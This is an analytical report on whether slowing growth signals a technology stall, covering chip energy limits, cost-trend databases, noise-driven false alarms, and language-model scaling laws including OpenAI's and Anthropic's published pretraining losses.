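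Physics also limits how little energy a chip can use, and one of these limits would have given warning of the clock-speed stall. At room temperature, the voltage on a conventional transistor's gate has to change by at least 60 millivolts to change the current tenfold. Heat causes this limit, so making the transistor smaller doesn't help. In a chip with billions of transistors, each one has to carry thousands of times less current when off than when on, which takes a few hundred millivolts before any allowance for speed.

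Supply voltages fell from about 5 volts in the early 1990s to little more than 1 volt in 2004. Lower voltages had kept chips cool as they got faster, but by 2002 the voltage could perhaps be halved only once more. Clock speed was still doubling every two years at the time, so its growth gave no warning of a stall. The voltage limit was a better warning, though it did not show exactly when the stall would come.

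Limits on the energy of computation are further away, and it is much harder to predict when chips will reach them. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A practical chip needs more, because random heat flips a bit with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. If a chip has 100 billion transistors and each switches a billion times a second, it makes about 3 × 10²⁷ switches a year. To keep errors below one a year, E must be at least 63 kT, about 90 times Landauer's minimum.

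Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses about 0.7 × 10⁻¹² joules for each 16-bit operation. How many more times its energy efficiency can double depends on how many logic gates one operation switches. The table uses two rough values for that number.

| Minimum energy per gate | Doublings left, 1,000 gates | Doublings left, 10,000 gates |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's minimum | 18 | 15 |
| One error a year | 11 | 8 |

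Even if efficiency were certain to double every two and a half years, the range from 8 to 18 doublings would span 25 years. The true figure for silicon is probably towards the low end or below it, because this calculation leaves out the energy chips spend moving data along wires, which is substantial.

### When is a ceiling binding?

A ceiling is only as reliable as the least certain term in its formula. The lithography limit depended on a wavelength, which is a physical quantity, but also on a lens, a resist and a customer preference, and those last three changed. Before relying on a ceiling, a forecaster should check which of its terms people are being paid to improve. The 60-millivolt limit does well on this test, though it applies only to transistors that work in the conventional way. Landauer's minimum applies to any computer that erases information, whatever its material.

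Whether a physical limit acts as a ceiling depends on the technology's purpose as much as on the physics. The speed of sound was a ceiling for airliners but not for military aircraft. In 1945 the official air speed record was a third of a doubling below the speed of sound at low altitude, and over the next twenty years the record more than tripled.

A binding ceiling also sets only the latest date for a stall, so having many doublings left doesn't guarantee further growth. Farm yields level off at about 80% of their potential and airliner speeds at about 85% of the speed of sound, in both cases because getting closer to the limit costs too much.

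### Scores

Distance to the ceiling counts as a readable signal here once two or fewer doublings remain, when the growth rate on an S-curve has fallen by a quarter. The ceiling for airliners was chosen partly in hindsight, since in 1970 Boeing still expected to pass it. Crop yields have no score because the published results report relative risks rather than counts of hits and false alarms.

| Series | Ceiling | Signal readable | Stall | Score | Lead time |
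|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner cruise speed | Speed of sound, 660 mph | 1936 | Yes, from 1959 | Hit | 23 years |
| Airliner cruise speed | Propeller limit, 370 to 520 mph | 1936 at the latest | No, a five-year pause | False alarm | – |
| Speed record | Speed of sound, 760 mph | 1923 | Not until 1965, far above the ceiling | False alarm | – |
| Feature size in optical lithography | 1.44 µm | Late 1970s | No | False alarm | – |

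## What do large databases of technology trends say about the signals?

Large databases suggest that a technology's long-run growth rate is a better guide to its future than its growth rate over the last few years, so a few slow years are weak evidence of a stall. The databases help check conclusions drawn from chips, aircraft, crops and drugs, which are famous partly because their trends ended or recovered dramatically. However, researchers built these databases to test cost forecasts, and they probably underrepresent technologies that stalled.

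### Forecasting the cost of 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting each formula only to data from before a chosen past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened later.

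Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law forecast best of the formulas, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

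Errors grew steadily with the forecast horizon. Nagy and colleagues measured each error as the gap between the logarithms of predicted and actual cost, and found that its square root rose by about 0.025 for each year further ahead. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. They expected a typical error of a factor of two for 2020 and more than five for 2030.

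### Steady growth with random shocks

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They modelled cost as a random walk with drift:

growth in year t = μ + noise in year t

Growth here means growth in how much of the product a dollar buys. Its long-run mean, μ (the drift), is fixed, and the noise has mean zero and standard deviation σ. A bad year has a lasting effect in this model, because the technology continues at the usual rate from a lower level instead of catching up with the old trend line.

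To forecast cost, they averaged the last few yearly changes and projected that average forward. If an observer averages m changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error of the logarithm of cost is

σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the mean, which adds the same error to the forecast every year. With five past changes and σ at 10%, the typical error is about 12% one year ahead, a factor of 1.7 after ten years and 2.7 after twenty.

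Farmer and Lafond compared this formula with 6,391 hindcasts of up to twenty years, each based on five yearly changes. Errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied, probably because good and bad years tend to come in runs (autocorrelation). Once they allowed for enough autocorrelation, the model matched the errors at all horizons.

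### Experience curves and marginal returns

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) applied the same method to Wright's law, using 51 technologies. It again used five yearly changes and horizons of up to twenty years, but its forecasts relied on the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would not have. Even with this advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law.

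The two laws perform alike because production usually grows at a steady percentage too. The yearly fall in cost is the growth rate of cumulative production multiplied by an exponent that measures learning. For solar panels, the exponent is 0.38 and cumulative production grew by 32% a year, so costs fell by about 12% a year. If that growth halved, Wright's law implies that costs would fall by only 6% a year, although manufacturers would still learn as much from each doubling.

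Telling the two laws apart requires cases where production grew unevenly, and these databases contain few. The Second World War provides some. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) cites a study of that period which found that stimulating demand did lower prices, as Wright's law predicts, but that a simple exponential trend predicted prices about as well as Wright's law did.

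Experience curves also show that a falling marginal return means little by itself. If a curve's exponent is below one, each additional unit produced adds less to what a dollar buys than the unit before. Lafond and colleagues estimate an exponent below one for 44 of the 51 technologies, including transistors, whose cost fell by almost 40% a year on average over 38 years. The seven exceptions all had slow production growth, which tends to inflate the estimated exponent because of how the method estimates production from before the records begin.

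Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, studied 28 fields of technology. In all of them, the logarithm of performance closely followed a straight line over time. Fewer than half showed an equally good relation between performance and the number of patents, and exponential improvement continued even in fields where patenting did not grow exponentially. The study measured how well trends fit whole records rather than how well they forecast, so it gives no forecast errors by horizon.

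A good fit to a straight line does not rule out a stall. Magee and colleagues treated a fit as good if it was statistically significant and its r², the share of the variation that the line explains, exceeded 0.7. If a technology improved at a constant exponential rate for the first half of its record and then stopped completely, a single straight line through its logarithm would still have an r² of 0.80, assuming no noise in the data.

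### How often does noise look like a slowdown?

The random walk makes it possible to calculate how often growth will seem to slow when nothing has changed. Suppose that yearly growth follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that each year is independent of the others. The average over n years then has a standard deviation of σ/√n. The chance that this average is less than half of μ, so that the doubling time seems to have more than doubled, is

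P = Φ(−√n × μ / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a five-year window with σ equal to μ, this is Φ(−1.12), or 13%. If σ is twice μ, it is Φ(−0.56), or 29%.

Autocorrelation makes slow spells more common. In Farmer and Lafond's version of the model, a fraction θ of each year's shock recurs in the following year. Their estimates of θ averaged 0.25 across technologies, but they needed 0.63 to reproduce the forecast errors they observed. The table gives the chance that growth over a five-year window is less than half the mean, with the total yearly scatter held constant.

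| σ divided by μ | Example | Independent years | θ = 0.25 | θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Transistors | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | DNA sequencing | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 1.5 | Solar panels | 23% | 26% | 28% |
| 2 | Phthalic anhydride, used in plastics | 29% | 32% | 34% |

The row for a ratio of 1 is the most typical, since the median ratio among the 53 technologies is about 1. Technologies that improve faster also tend to have more scatter, so their trends are not necessarily easier to read. A thirty-year record contains six separate five-year windows, and for a typical technology the chance that at least one of them looks like a halving of growth is 57%, even if the years are independent.

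Waiting longer reduces these false alarms only slowly. To bring their rate down to 5% for a typical technology, an observer would need to average about 11 years of growth if the years are independent, and about 20 if θ is 0.63. The warning would then come too late, because a stall takes at most ten years to establish under the scoring rule. For transistors, three years would be enough if the years are independent. A complete stop is also easier to recognise than a halving. If σ equals μ and the years are independent, noise alone makes average growth over five years zero or negative only about 1% of the time.

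These rates limit how far anyone can trust even a very good signal. Suppose 10 out of 100 technologies are about to stall, and growth halves before every one of those stalls. Noise would produce the same signal in about 12 of the other 90, or 18 if θ is 0.63, so more than half of the warnings would be false.

### Does a recent slow spell improve forecasts?

If a technology's mean growth rate drifts over time, recent years should predict its future better than distant ones, whereas with a constant mean the longest record available should give the best forecast. Farmer and Lafond tested this by basing forecasts on between 4 and 16 yearly changes. Errors fell as the record lengthened, by about as much as a constant mean would imply. With σ at 10% and independent years, using 16 changes instead of 5 cuts the typical error after twenty years from a factor of 2.7 to 2.0.

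A slow spell is weak evidence of slow growth in the near future. If θ is 0.63, after a year of below-average growth, expected growth for the next year is also below average, by about 45% as much. After that, expected growth returns to the average. Allowing for this effect improved forecasts by only a few percent, even one year ahead.

Solar power is a good example of the long-run average doing better. Nagy and colleagues' data ended in 2009, just after the silicon shortage had raised prices, but they extrapolated the whole trend since 1977, and panel prices soon collapsed. Chips are a less dramatic case. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a forecast by Zhang and colleagues, who fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. Actual counts through 2018 all fell within their prediction intervals, although Intel had by then admitted that its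 two-year cycle was slipping.

Other evidence suggests that extrapolating a trend can overestimate progress. In Farmer and Lafond's data, progress was slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, though few of their records are long enough to test this. In the five-year test by Sood and colleagues, a forecast of no change was more accurate than an exponential trend. But in a comparison covering six energy technologies, reported in the 2024 review, every forecasting method, including expert judgement, tended to underestimate how quickly costs would fall.

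These averages do not show whether an unusually deep or long slow spell is informative, because a method can forecast well on average and still fail in the few cases that end in a stall. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that their data contain several clear breaks in trend, which they did not model separately. They conclude only that such breaks are not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts overall.

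### Direct tests for changing rates

A few studies have looked for changes in the rate of improvement. *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve Analyses*, a report from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, examined eight energy technologies, including fluorescent lamps, fuel cells and home solar systems. Five of the eight experience curves had a bend, after which costs fell faster with each doubling of production. The report links these bends to government standards and subsidies. But its sample was limited to technologies with a history of such programmes, so it provides little evidence about how often learning speeds up elsewhere.

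*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* also found acceleration, with doubling times shrinking over the long run in all six trends it examined. Its data track the best performance at each date, whatever the underlying technology, so a method that stalled disappears from the series once a better one overtakes it.

Evidence from individual products is less encouraging. *Projecting Future Costs with Improvement Curves* (Johnstone, 2022) cites research by Fox and colleagues that used data from earlier production batches to forecast the labour needed for later ones. Even under the best conditions, with a nearly identical product made in one factory without interruption, the forecasts were off by about 25%. Johnstone attributes this mainly to the learning curve, which often bends over a product's life. Such a bend in one product's curve does not imply that the wider technology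 is stalling.

### Which technologies are missing?

Databases of technology trends contain the technologies that somebody measured for a long time. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) report that just over 30 fields have reliable measurements, and that these account for less than 15% of US patents. Software and clinical medicine have rarely, if ever, had such measurements. Lafond and colleagues warn that their own data, drawn from published experience curves, probably have a strong sample bias.

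Several features of the data make stalls hard to find:

- **Success.** Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken figures for both cost and production. A technology that failed early would rarely leave such a record.
- **Abandonment.** When manufacturers give up a product, its series ends. If growth had been slow for six years by then, nobody can say whether the spell would have lasted the ten years that count as a stall. Production rarely fell much in Nagy and colleagues' data, so declining industries are nearly absent.
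- **Screening.** Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies without a statistically significant fall in cost. Some, such as crude oil, may never have had a trend to lose. But the same test would usually exclude a technology that improved for five years and then stood still for ten, if its scatter was as large as its early growth rate.
- **Short records.** Only 16 of the 53 remaining series cover twenty years or more, enough for ten years of normal growth followed by a ten-year stall. Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53, and many of those series stop around 1972 because they come from a book published that year. They therefore miss the oil price rises that began in 1973.

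All four make steady growth look more common than it is. Famous cases probably have the opposite bias, so the true share of slowdowns that turn into stalls may well lie between the share in the databases and the share among famous cases.

### How to test the signals on a database

No database study appears to have tested whether a longer doubling time or a lower marginal return predicts a stall. Such a test could use the same hindcasting method. For each year of each series, the analyst would compare growth over the last five years with average growth in all earlier years, and record a signal if growth had fallen by half. The analyst would then check whether the following years met the definition of a stall, and count hits, false alarms, misses and correct all-clears. Testing the marginal return would also require yearly figures for research spending or another input, which most of these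 series lack.

The results would need to be compared with chance. Farmer and Lafond generated artificial series with a constant mean and realistic scatter to check their forecast errors, and the same series would show how many signals and stalls arise from noise alone. If σ equals μ, average growth over ten years falls below a quarter of the mean in about 1% of cases when years are independent and in 4% when θ is 0.63. If σ is twice μ, the figures are 12% and 19%. A signal would have predictive value only if stalls followed it more often than in the artificial series.

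Existing records are probably too few to answer the question convincingly. Even if a quarter of the 16 longer series contained a stall, that would be only four stalls. A better database would follow every technology from a fixed starting list, such as all the products in an old industrial catalogue, and record why each series ended.

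## Do diminishing returns to compute signal a stall?

Diminishing returns to compute do not signal a stall in AI, because the formula that describes how language models improve predicts them at every scale. Evidence of a stall would have to come from models improving less than the formula predicts, or from compute growing more slowly.

### The scaling law

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large collection of text. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, before any later training. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

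Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and described their losses with one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text.

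Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so compute is C ≈ 6ND. With a fixed budget, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. At the best split, a 1% larger model would reduce the loss by as much as 1% more text, which means

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two terms therefore stay in a fixed ratio as the budget grows. For that to happen, N has to grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Substituting these into the two terms gives the same power of C in both, so the reducible loss, L − E, is

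L − E = k × C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α + β)

where k is a constant.

The 2022 study estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, which makes γ about 0.15. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.70, so the loss falls by about 30%. The table uses the unrounded 2022 constants, and its lower rows are extrapolations far beyond the range of the original experiments.

| Compute, operations | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase | Gain per extra 10²² operations |
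|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 0.42 | 2.11 | – | – |
| 10²³ | 0.30 | 1.99 | 0.126 | 0.014 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.21 | 1.90 | 0.088 | 0.00098 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.14 | 1.84 | 0.062 | 0.000069 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.10 | 1.79 | 0.043 | 0.0000048 |

The last column shows the marginal return, which falls by 93% with every tenfold increase in compute. It would fall by the same 93% if all the runs were a million times smaller. Anyone who treated falling returns as a warning of a stall would therefore have seen that warning throughout the history of language models.

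OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ operations to train, and GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. By the formula, the gain from one more operation fell nearly 20,000-fold between them. Yet METR's time horizon, the task length at which models succeed half the time, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Under the scoring rule, the falling marginal return to compute counts as a false alarm so far.

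### Corrected and newer constants

The 2022 constants are now mainly of historical interest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the losses of 240 of the original models from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula, obtaining constants that fit the data clearly better. The original fitting program had averaged the errors over all models instead of summing them, which made it stop too early. The program also produced error ranges so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

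More recent fits use other models and other text. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted the same formula to two collections of training runs, Farseer and one of their own. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) gives constants for a collection of educational web pages.

| Fit | α | β | γ | Cut in reducible loss per tenfold compute |
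|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 30% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 34% |
| Videau and colleagues, 2026, Farseer runs | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 25% |
| Videau and colleagues, 2026, own runs | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 31% |
| Educational web pages, 2026 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 22% |

The lower values from 2026 do not show that returns have worsened since 2022. Videau and colleagues got both 25% and 31% in the same year with the same method, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of models and text. A fall in γ would be evidence of worsening returns only if it appeared in one series of models tested on the same text.

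### What would count as news

A real departure from the law would be easiest to see on a log-log plot of loss against compute. If the plot uses reducible loss, the law is a straight line with slope −γ.

| Change | How it would look |
|---|---|
| Losses above an advance prediction | New points lie above the line and its margin of error |
| A shrinking exponent | The line for reducible loss gets shallower |
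| E close to the current loss | Total loss flattens out, while the line for reducible loss stays straight |
| Exhausted data | Points leave the line and level off above E |
| Slower growth of compute | Points stay on the line, but each year's point is closer to the last |

Forecasts published before training are the cleanest test. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a description of models from an open research project, reports one for a model with 25 billion parameters, trained with 10²³ operations. The forecast was based on runs with 300 times less compute and came within 0.2% of the final loss. Under the 2022 constants, lowering the loss by 0.2% at that scale would take about 9% more compute. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the project also predicted a loss of 2.252 for a model of a different design, and that the actual loss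 was lower. The law therefore still held at 10²³ operations, although GPT-4 used about 200 times as many.

A missed forecast may reflect a slightly wrong formula rather than a stall. When Videau and colleagues used their own smaller runs to predict runs of about 10²² operations, the standard formula missed by 5.2% on average, nearly as much as the gain of about 6% that the next tenfold increase in compute would bring at that scale. The error fell to 0.7% when they raised the sum of the formula's two reducible terms, one for model size and one for data, to a fitted power k. The standard formula treats the effects of model size and data as independent, but in their runs increasing both together helped more than the separate effects implied.

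An error in the exponent also matters more the further the curve is extrapolated. If γ is wrong by 0.01, the predicted reducible loss is off by about 2% after one tenfold increase in compute and 7% after three. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends checking the trial runs' errors for a trend, which can reveal a changing slope or floor before a developer commits to a larger budget.

A shrinking exponent is hard to distinguish from a badly estimated loss floor. Suppose the 2024 constants are exactly right, with the floor E at 1.82, but an analyst subtracts the 2022 value of 1.69. The apparent exponent then falls from 0.11 at 10²³ operations to 0.06 at 10²⁶, so returns seem to have dropped sharply even though the scaling law hasn't changed.

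Estimates of E are too uncertain to say how close the floor is. At the budget of Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their law, the 2022 and 2024 constants give similar total losses, 1.92 and 1.97. But the reducible part is 0.22 with the 2022 constants and 0.16 with the 2024 ones, so they differ by almost a third on how much further the loss could fall. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that adding or subtracting a constant from every model's parameter count moved E between 1.57 and 1.90. Researchers' parameter counts do differ, because some leave out the parameters that represent the vocabulary.

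The choice of formula matters even more. On the Farseer runs, Videau and colleagues estimated E, the floor on loss, at 0.45 with the standard formula and 0.03 with their own. Under the standard formula, each tenfold increase in compute removes 25% of the small amount of loss above the floor, while under theirs it removes about 15% of a much larger amount. None of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data cannot distinguish a slowly falling term from a constant one, and they don't conclude that the floor is near zero. Ceilings inferred from the early part of an S-curve have the same weakness.

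Running out of text would impose a higher floor on loss. When compute is split optimally between model size and data, limited model size accounts for about half of the reducible loss and limited data for the other half. If the supply of new text ended at that point, even an infinitely large model could remove only the half due to model size. Developers can postpone this by repeating text or having a model paraphrase it. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a scaling law for such training to models with 14 and 30 million parameters, then predicted the losses of models up to 20 times larger, some of them trained on the same text 64 times. The typical error was about 8%, so the test could not detect a modest departure from the scaling law.

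### If compute grows more slowly

Slower growth in compute would delay progress even if the scaling law held. With a scaling exponent γ of 0.15, the reducible loss falls by 19% a year if compute quadruples each year, but by only 10% if compute doubles.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimated the effect on METR's time horizon. It assumes that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that efficiency improves through experiments, which need compute too. Under these assumptions, the growth rate of efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at steady rates up to 2025, so the model implies

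growth of time horizon = c × growth of compute

where c is a constant. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the time horizon.

The study checked part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same training methods and differ only in compute. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for all models and benchmarks explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for models whose compute was not split optimally. Most of these horizons were inferred from benchmark scores, and the line levelled off slightly at the top.

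The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply that compute growth will slow from about 2028. Models would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the slight levelling off is real, the delays would be longer still, with week-long tasks at 50% reliability delayed by seven years instead of two.

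The result depends heavily on the assumption that compute, not labour, limits research. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth would still reduce the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. But the model assumes that AI systems cannot speed up research without more compute. The projected dates also start from the trend up to 2025, and a slowdown in compute would not delay any milestone that models reach before it begins.

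Even a marked slowdown of this kind isn't necessarily a stall. The time horizon and OpenAI's compute had grown at nearly the same rate, doubling about every seven months. Under the scoring rule, the time horizon would stall only if compute growth fell below about 35% a year, a doubling time of 28 months, and stayed there for 21 months.

### Small gains in loss, large gains in ability

Loss measures prediction error, and a small reduction in it can make a large difference to what a model can do. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in prediction is the key to understanding advances in AI. According to OpenAI's figures, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on the company's test data. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Its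 total loss was only 16% lower, but that may be a large share of the reducible loss, depending on the lowest loss achievable.

Scores on individual tasks can also stay flat while the loss improves. In Marin's *About Delphi*, models trained with less than about 10²¹ operations score close to chance on standard tests, even though the probabilities they give to correct answers rise smoothly. Someone who looked only at test scores would see no return to compute at first and then a sudden one.

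Researchers disagree about how well average loss predicts task performance. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* found that models with the same loss performed equally well on tasks, whether they had trained on repeated or paraphrased text. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that averaging over all tokens hides changes that matter for particular tasks. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) forecast task success directly from compute, but the forecasts were useful only when the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute.

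Later training further weakens the link between pretraining loss and capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn by trial and reward to write code or solve science problems. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives Anthropic's figures for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3. Capability can therefore rise while pretraining loss stays flat, so even a real departure from the scaling law would not establish that AI as a whole had stalled.

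### When costs outrun benefits

The philosopher Toby Ord is less impressed by the scaling laws. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points to a 2020 OpenAI study in which halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times as much compute. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Ord told 80,000 Hours that another halving would take a million times more compute again, and that a third would probably be out of reach. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each level of accuracy, but Ord thinks they don't change how steeply it rises from one level to the next.

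The factor of a million depends on using total loss. Halving the reducible loss takes about 88 times the compute with the 2022 constants and 49 times with the 2024 constants. Ord also notes that the Chinchilla results curve away from a straight line on logarithmic axes, and takes this as a sign of even worse scaling. But an irreducible loss would produce such a curve even if the reducible loss kept falling at its usual rate.

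Neither version measures what a better model is worth. Ord accepts that financial returns could rise much faster than accuracy, perhaps fast enough to justify the cost. A reader in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* considers valuing AI work at a constant human wage, so that a task twice as long would be worth twice as much and could justify at most twice the compute. The reader finds this assumption implausible. The response *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series* suggests that a $100,000 query could be worthwhile if it solved an open research problem that a $100 query could not. The recent results in mathematics make that more plausible, though they don't show that such queries are worth their price.

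Ord expected developers to return to pretraining because the rapid gains from reinforcement learning could not last. Progress in pretraining has since sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before.

Ord's argument is stronger as a warning about budgets. Scaling can continue as long as each generation of models earns enough to pay for the next and there is enough power, chips and training data. With the 2024 constants, halving the reducible loss of a $1 billion training run would take a $49 billion run, and halving it again would take one costing $2.4 trillion, unless chips became cheaper or training methods improved.

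## Was the flat pretraining loss of 2023 to 2025 a stall?

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly fell for almost three years after GPT-4, but this was a slowdown, not a stall. The loss began to fall quickly again early in 2026, and OpenAI's models had become much more capable in the meantime. Outsiders had only rumours of the flat period while it lasted, and the figures came out nine months after it ended.

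### The reports of a wall

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that AI scaling was running into a limit. The Information wrote that Orion, OpenAI's forthcoming model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left that year, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that there was no wall.

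These reports relied largely on unnamed employees' impressions of unreleased models. They often mentioned scaling laws but gave no loss figures, so nobody outside the companies could tell what had gone wrong. The problem would have counted against the scaling laws only if larger models had missed the losses that the laws predict. The models might instead have reached those losses and still been less useful than hoped, or the companies might not have scaled up very much.

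### OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of 13 of the company's base models (models that have only been pretrained). OpenAI measured all of them on the same text, which it had kept out of their training data. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that the text came from the company's internal source code.

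GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news, and recent models are below 0.8. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, and GPT-4 gave it 40%. At a loss of 0.76, where OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics began, the typical probability is 47%.

Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to the series. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR also gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

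The first of those two lines averages a sharp drop and a flat stretch. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, while GPT-4o, o1 and o3, released over the following two years, all stayed within 0.01 of GPT-4. Only GPT-4.5 stood out in those years, with a loss of 0.876. Epoch AI dates GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a year apart, so loss has fallen only about twice as fast since February 2026 as it did between those two models.

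Two weeks later Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the same kind of curve for Anthropic's models. According to METR, as summarised by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling before then while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, not the levels. If pretraining had reached a general limit in 2023, because text had run out or the scaling law had failed, Anthropic's loss should have flattened too.

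### Why the loss went flat and then fell

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI stopped scaling up pretraining for a while and then caught up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That date is close to METR's breakpoint. Outside estimates put a very large training run at three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 were long enough for one or more further increases in scale.

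A rough calculation supports this view. If the reducible loss had kept shrinking after GPT-4 at the same percentage rate as between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the total loss would have reached 0.76 by late 2026, assuming a floor of 0.68, the lowest level that OpenAI has said it expects to approach. With a floor of 0.5, it would have reached 0.71. OpenAI's actual loss of 0.76 is no lower than an uninterrupted trend would have given, so the earlier delay is enough to explain the fast fall. But the calculation takes its rate from a single pair of models, and catching up at OpenAI wouldn't explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster.

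Brockman was talking about research, so better training methods are also part of the explanation, and the published series can't separate their effect from that of larger training runs. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the series as confirmation that pretraining never plateaued and only became less fashionable than reinforcement learning, but would still like to see the losses plotted against training compute instead of release dates. That plot would settle most of the argument, because it would distinguish a pause in scaling from a failure of the scaling law.

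GPT-4.5 offers a partial test, because it was the largest model OpenAI had trained and was the Orion of the press reports. Observers commonly estimated that it used about ten times GPT-4's compute. By the 2022 and 2024 scaling-law fits, ten times the compute removes 30% to 34% of the reducible loss. With a loss floor of 0.68 or lower, GPT-4.5 should have improved on GPT-4 by about 0.07 or more, but it improved by only 0.034. The employees who were disappointed in Orion may well have been right about that model. But pretraining had evidently not reached a limit, since OpenAI later achieved a much lower loss.

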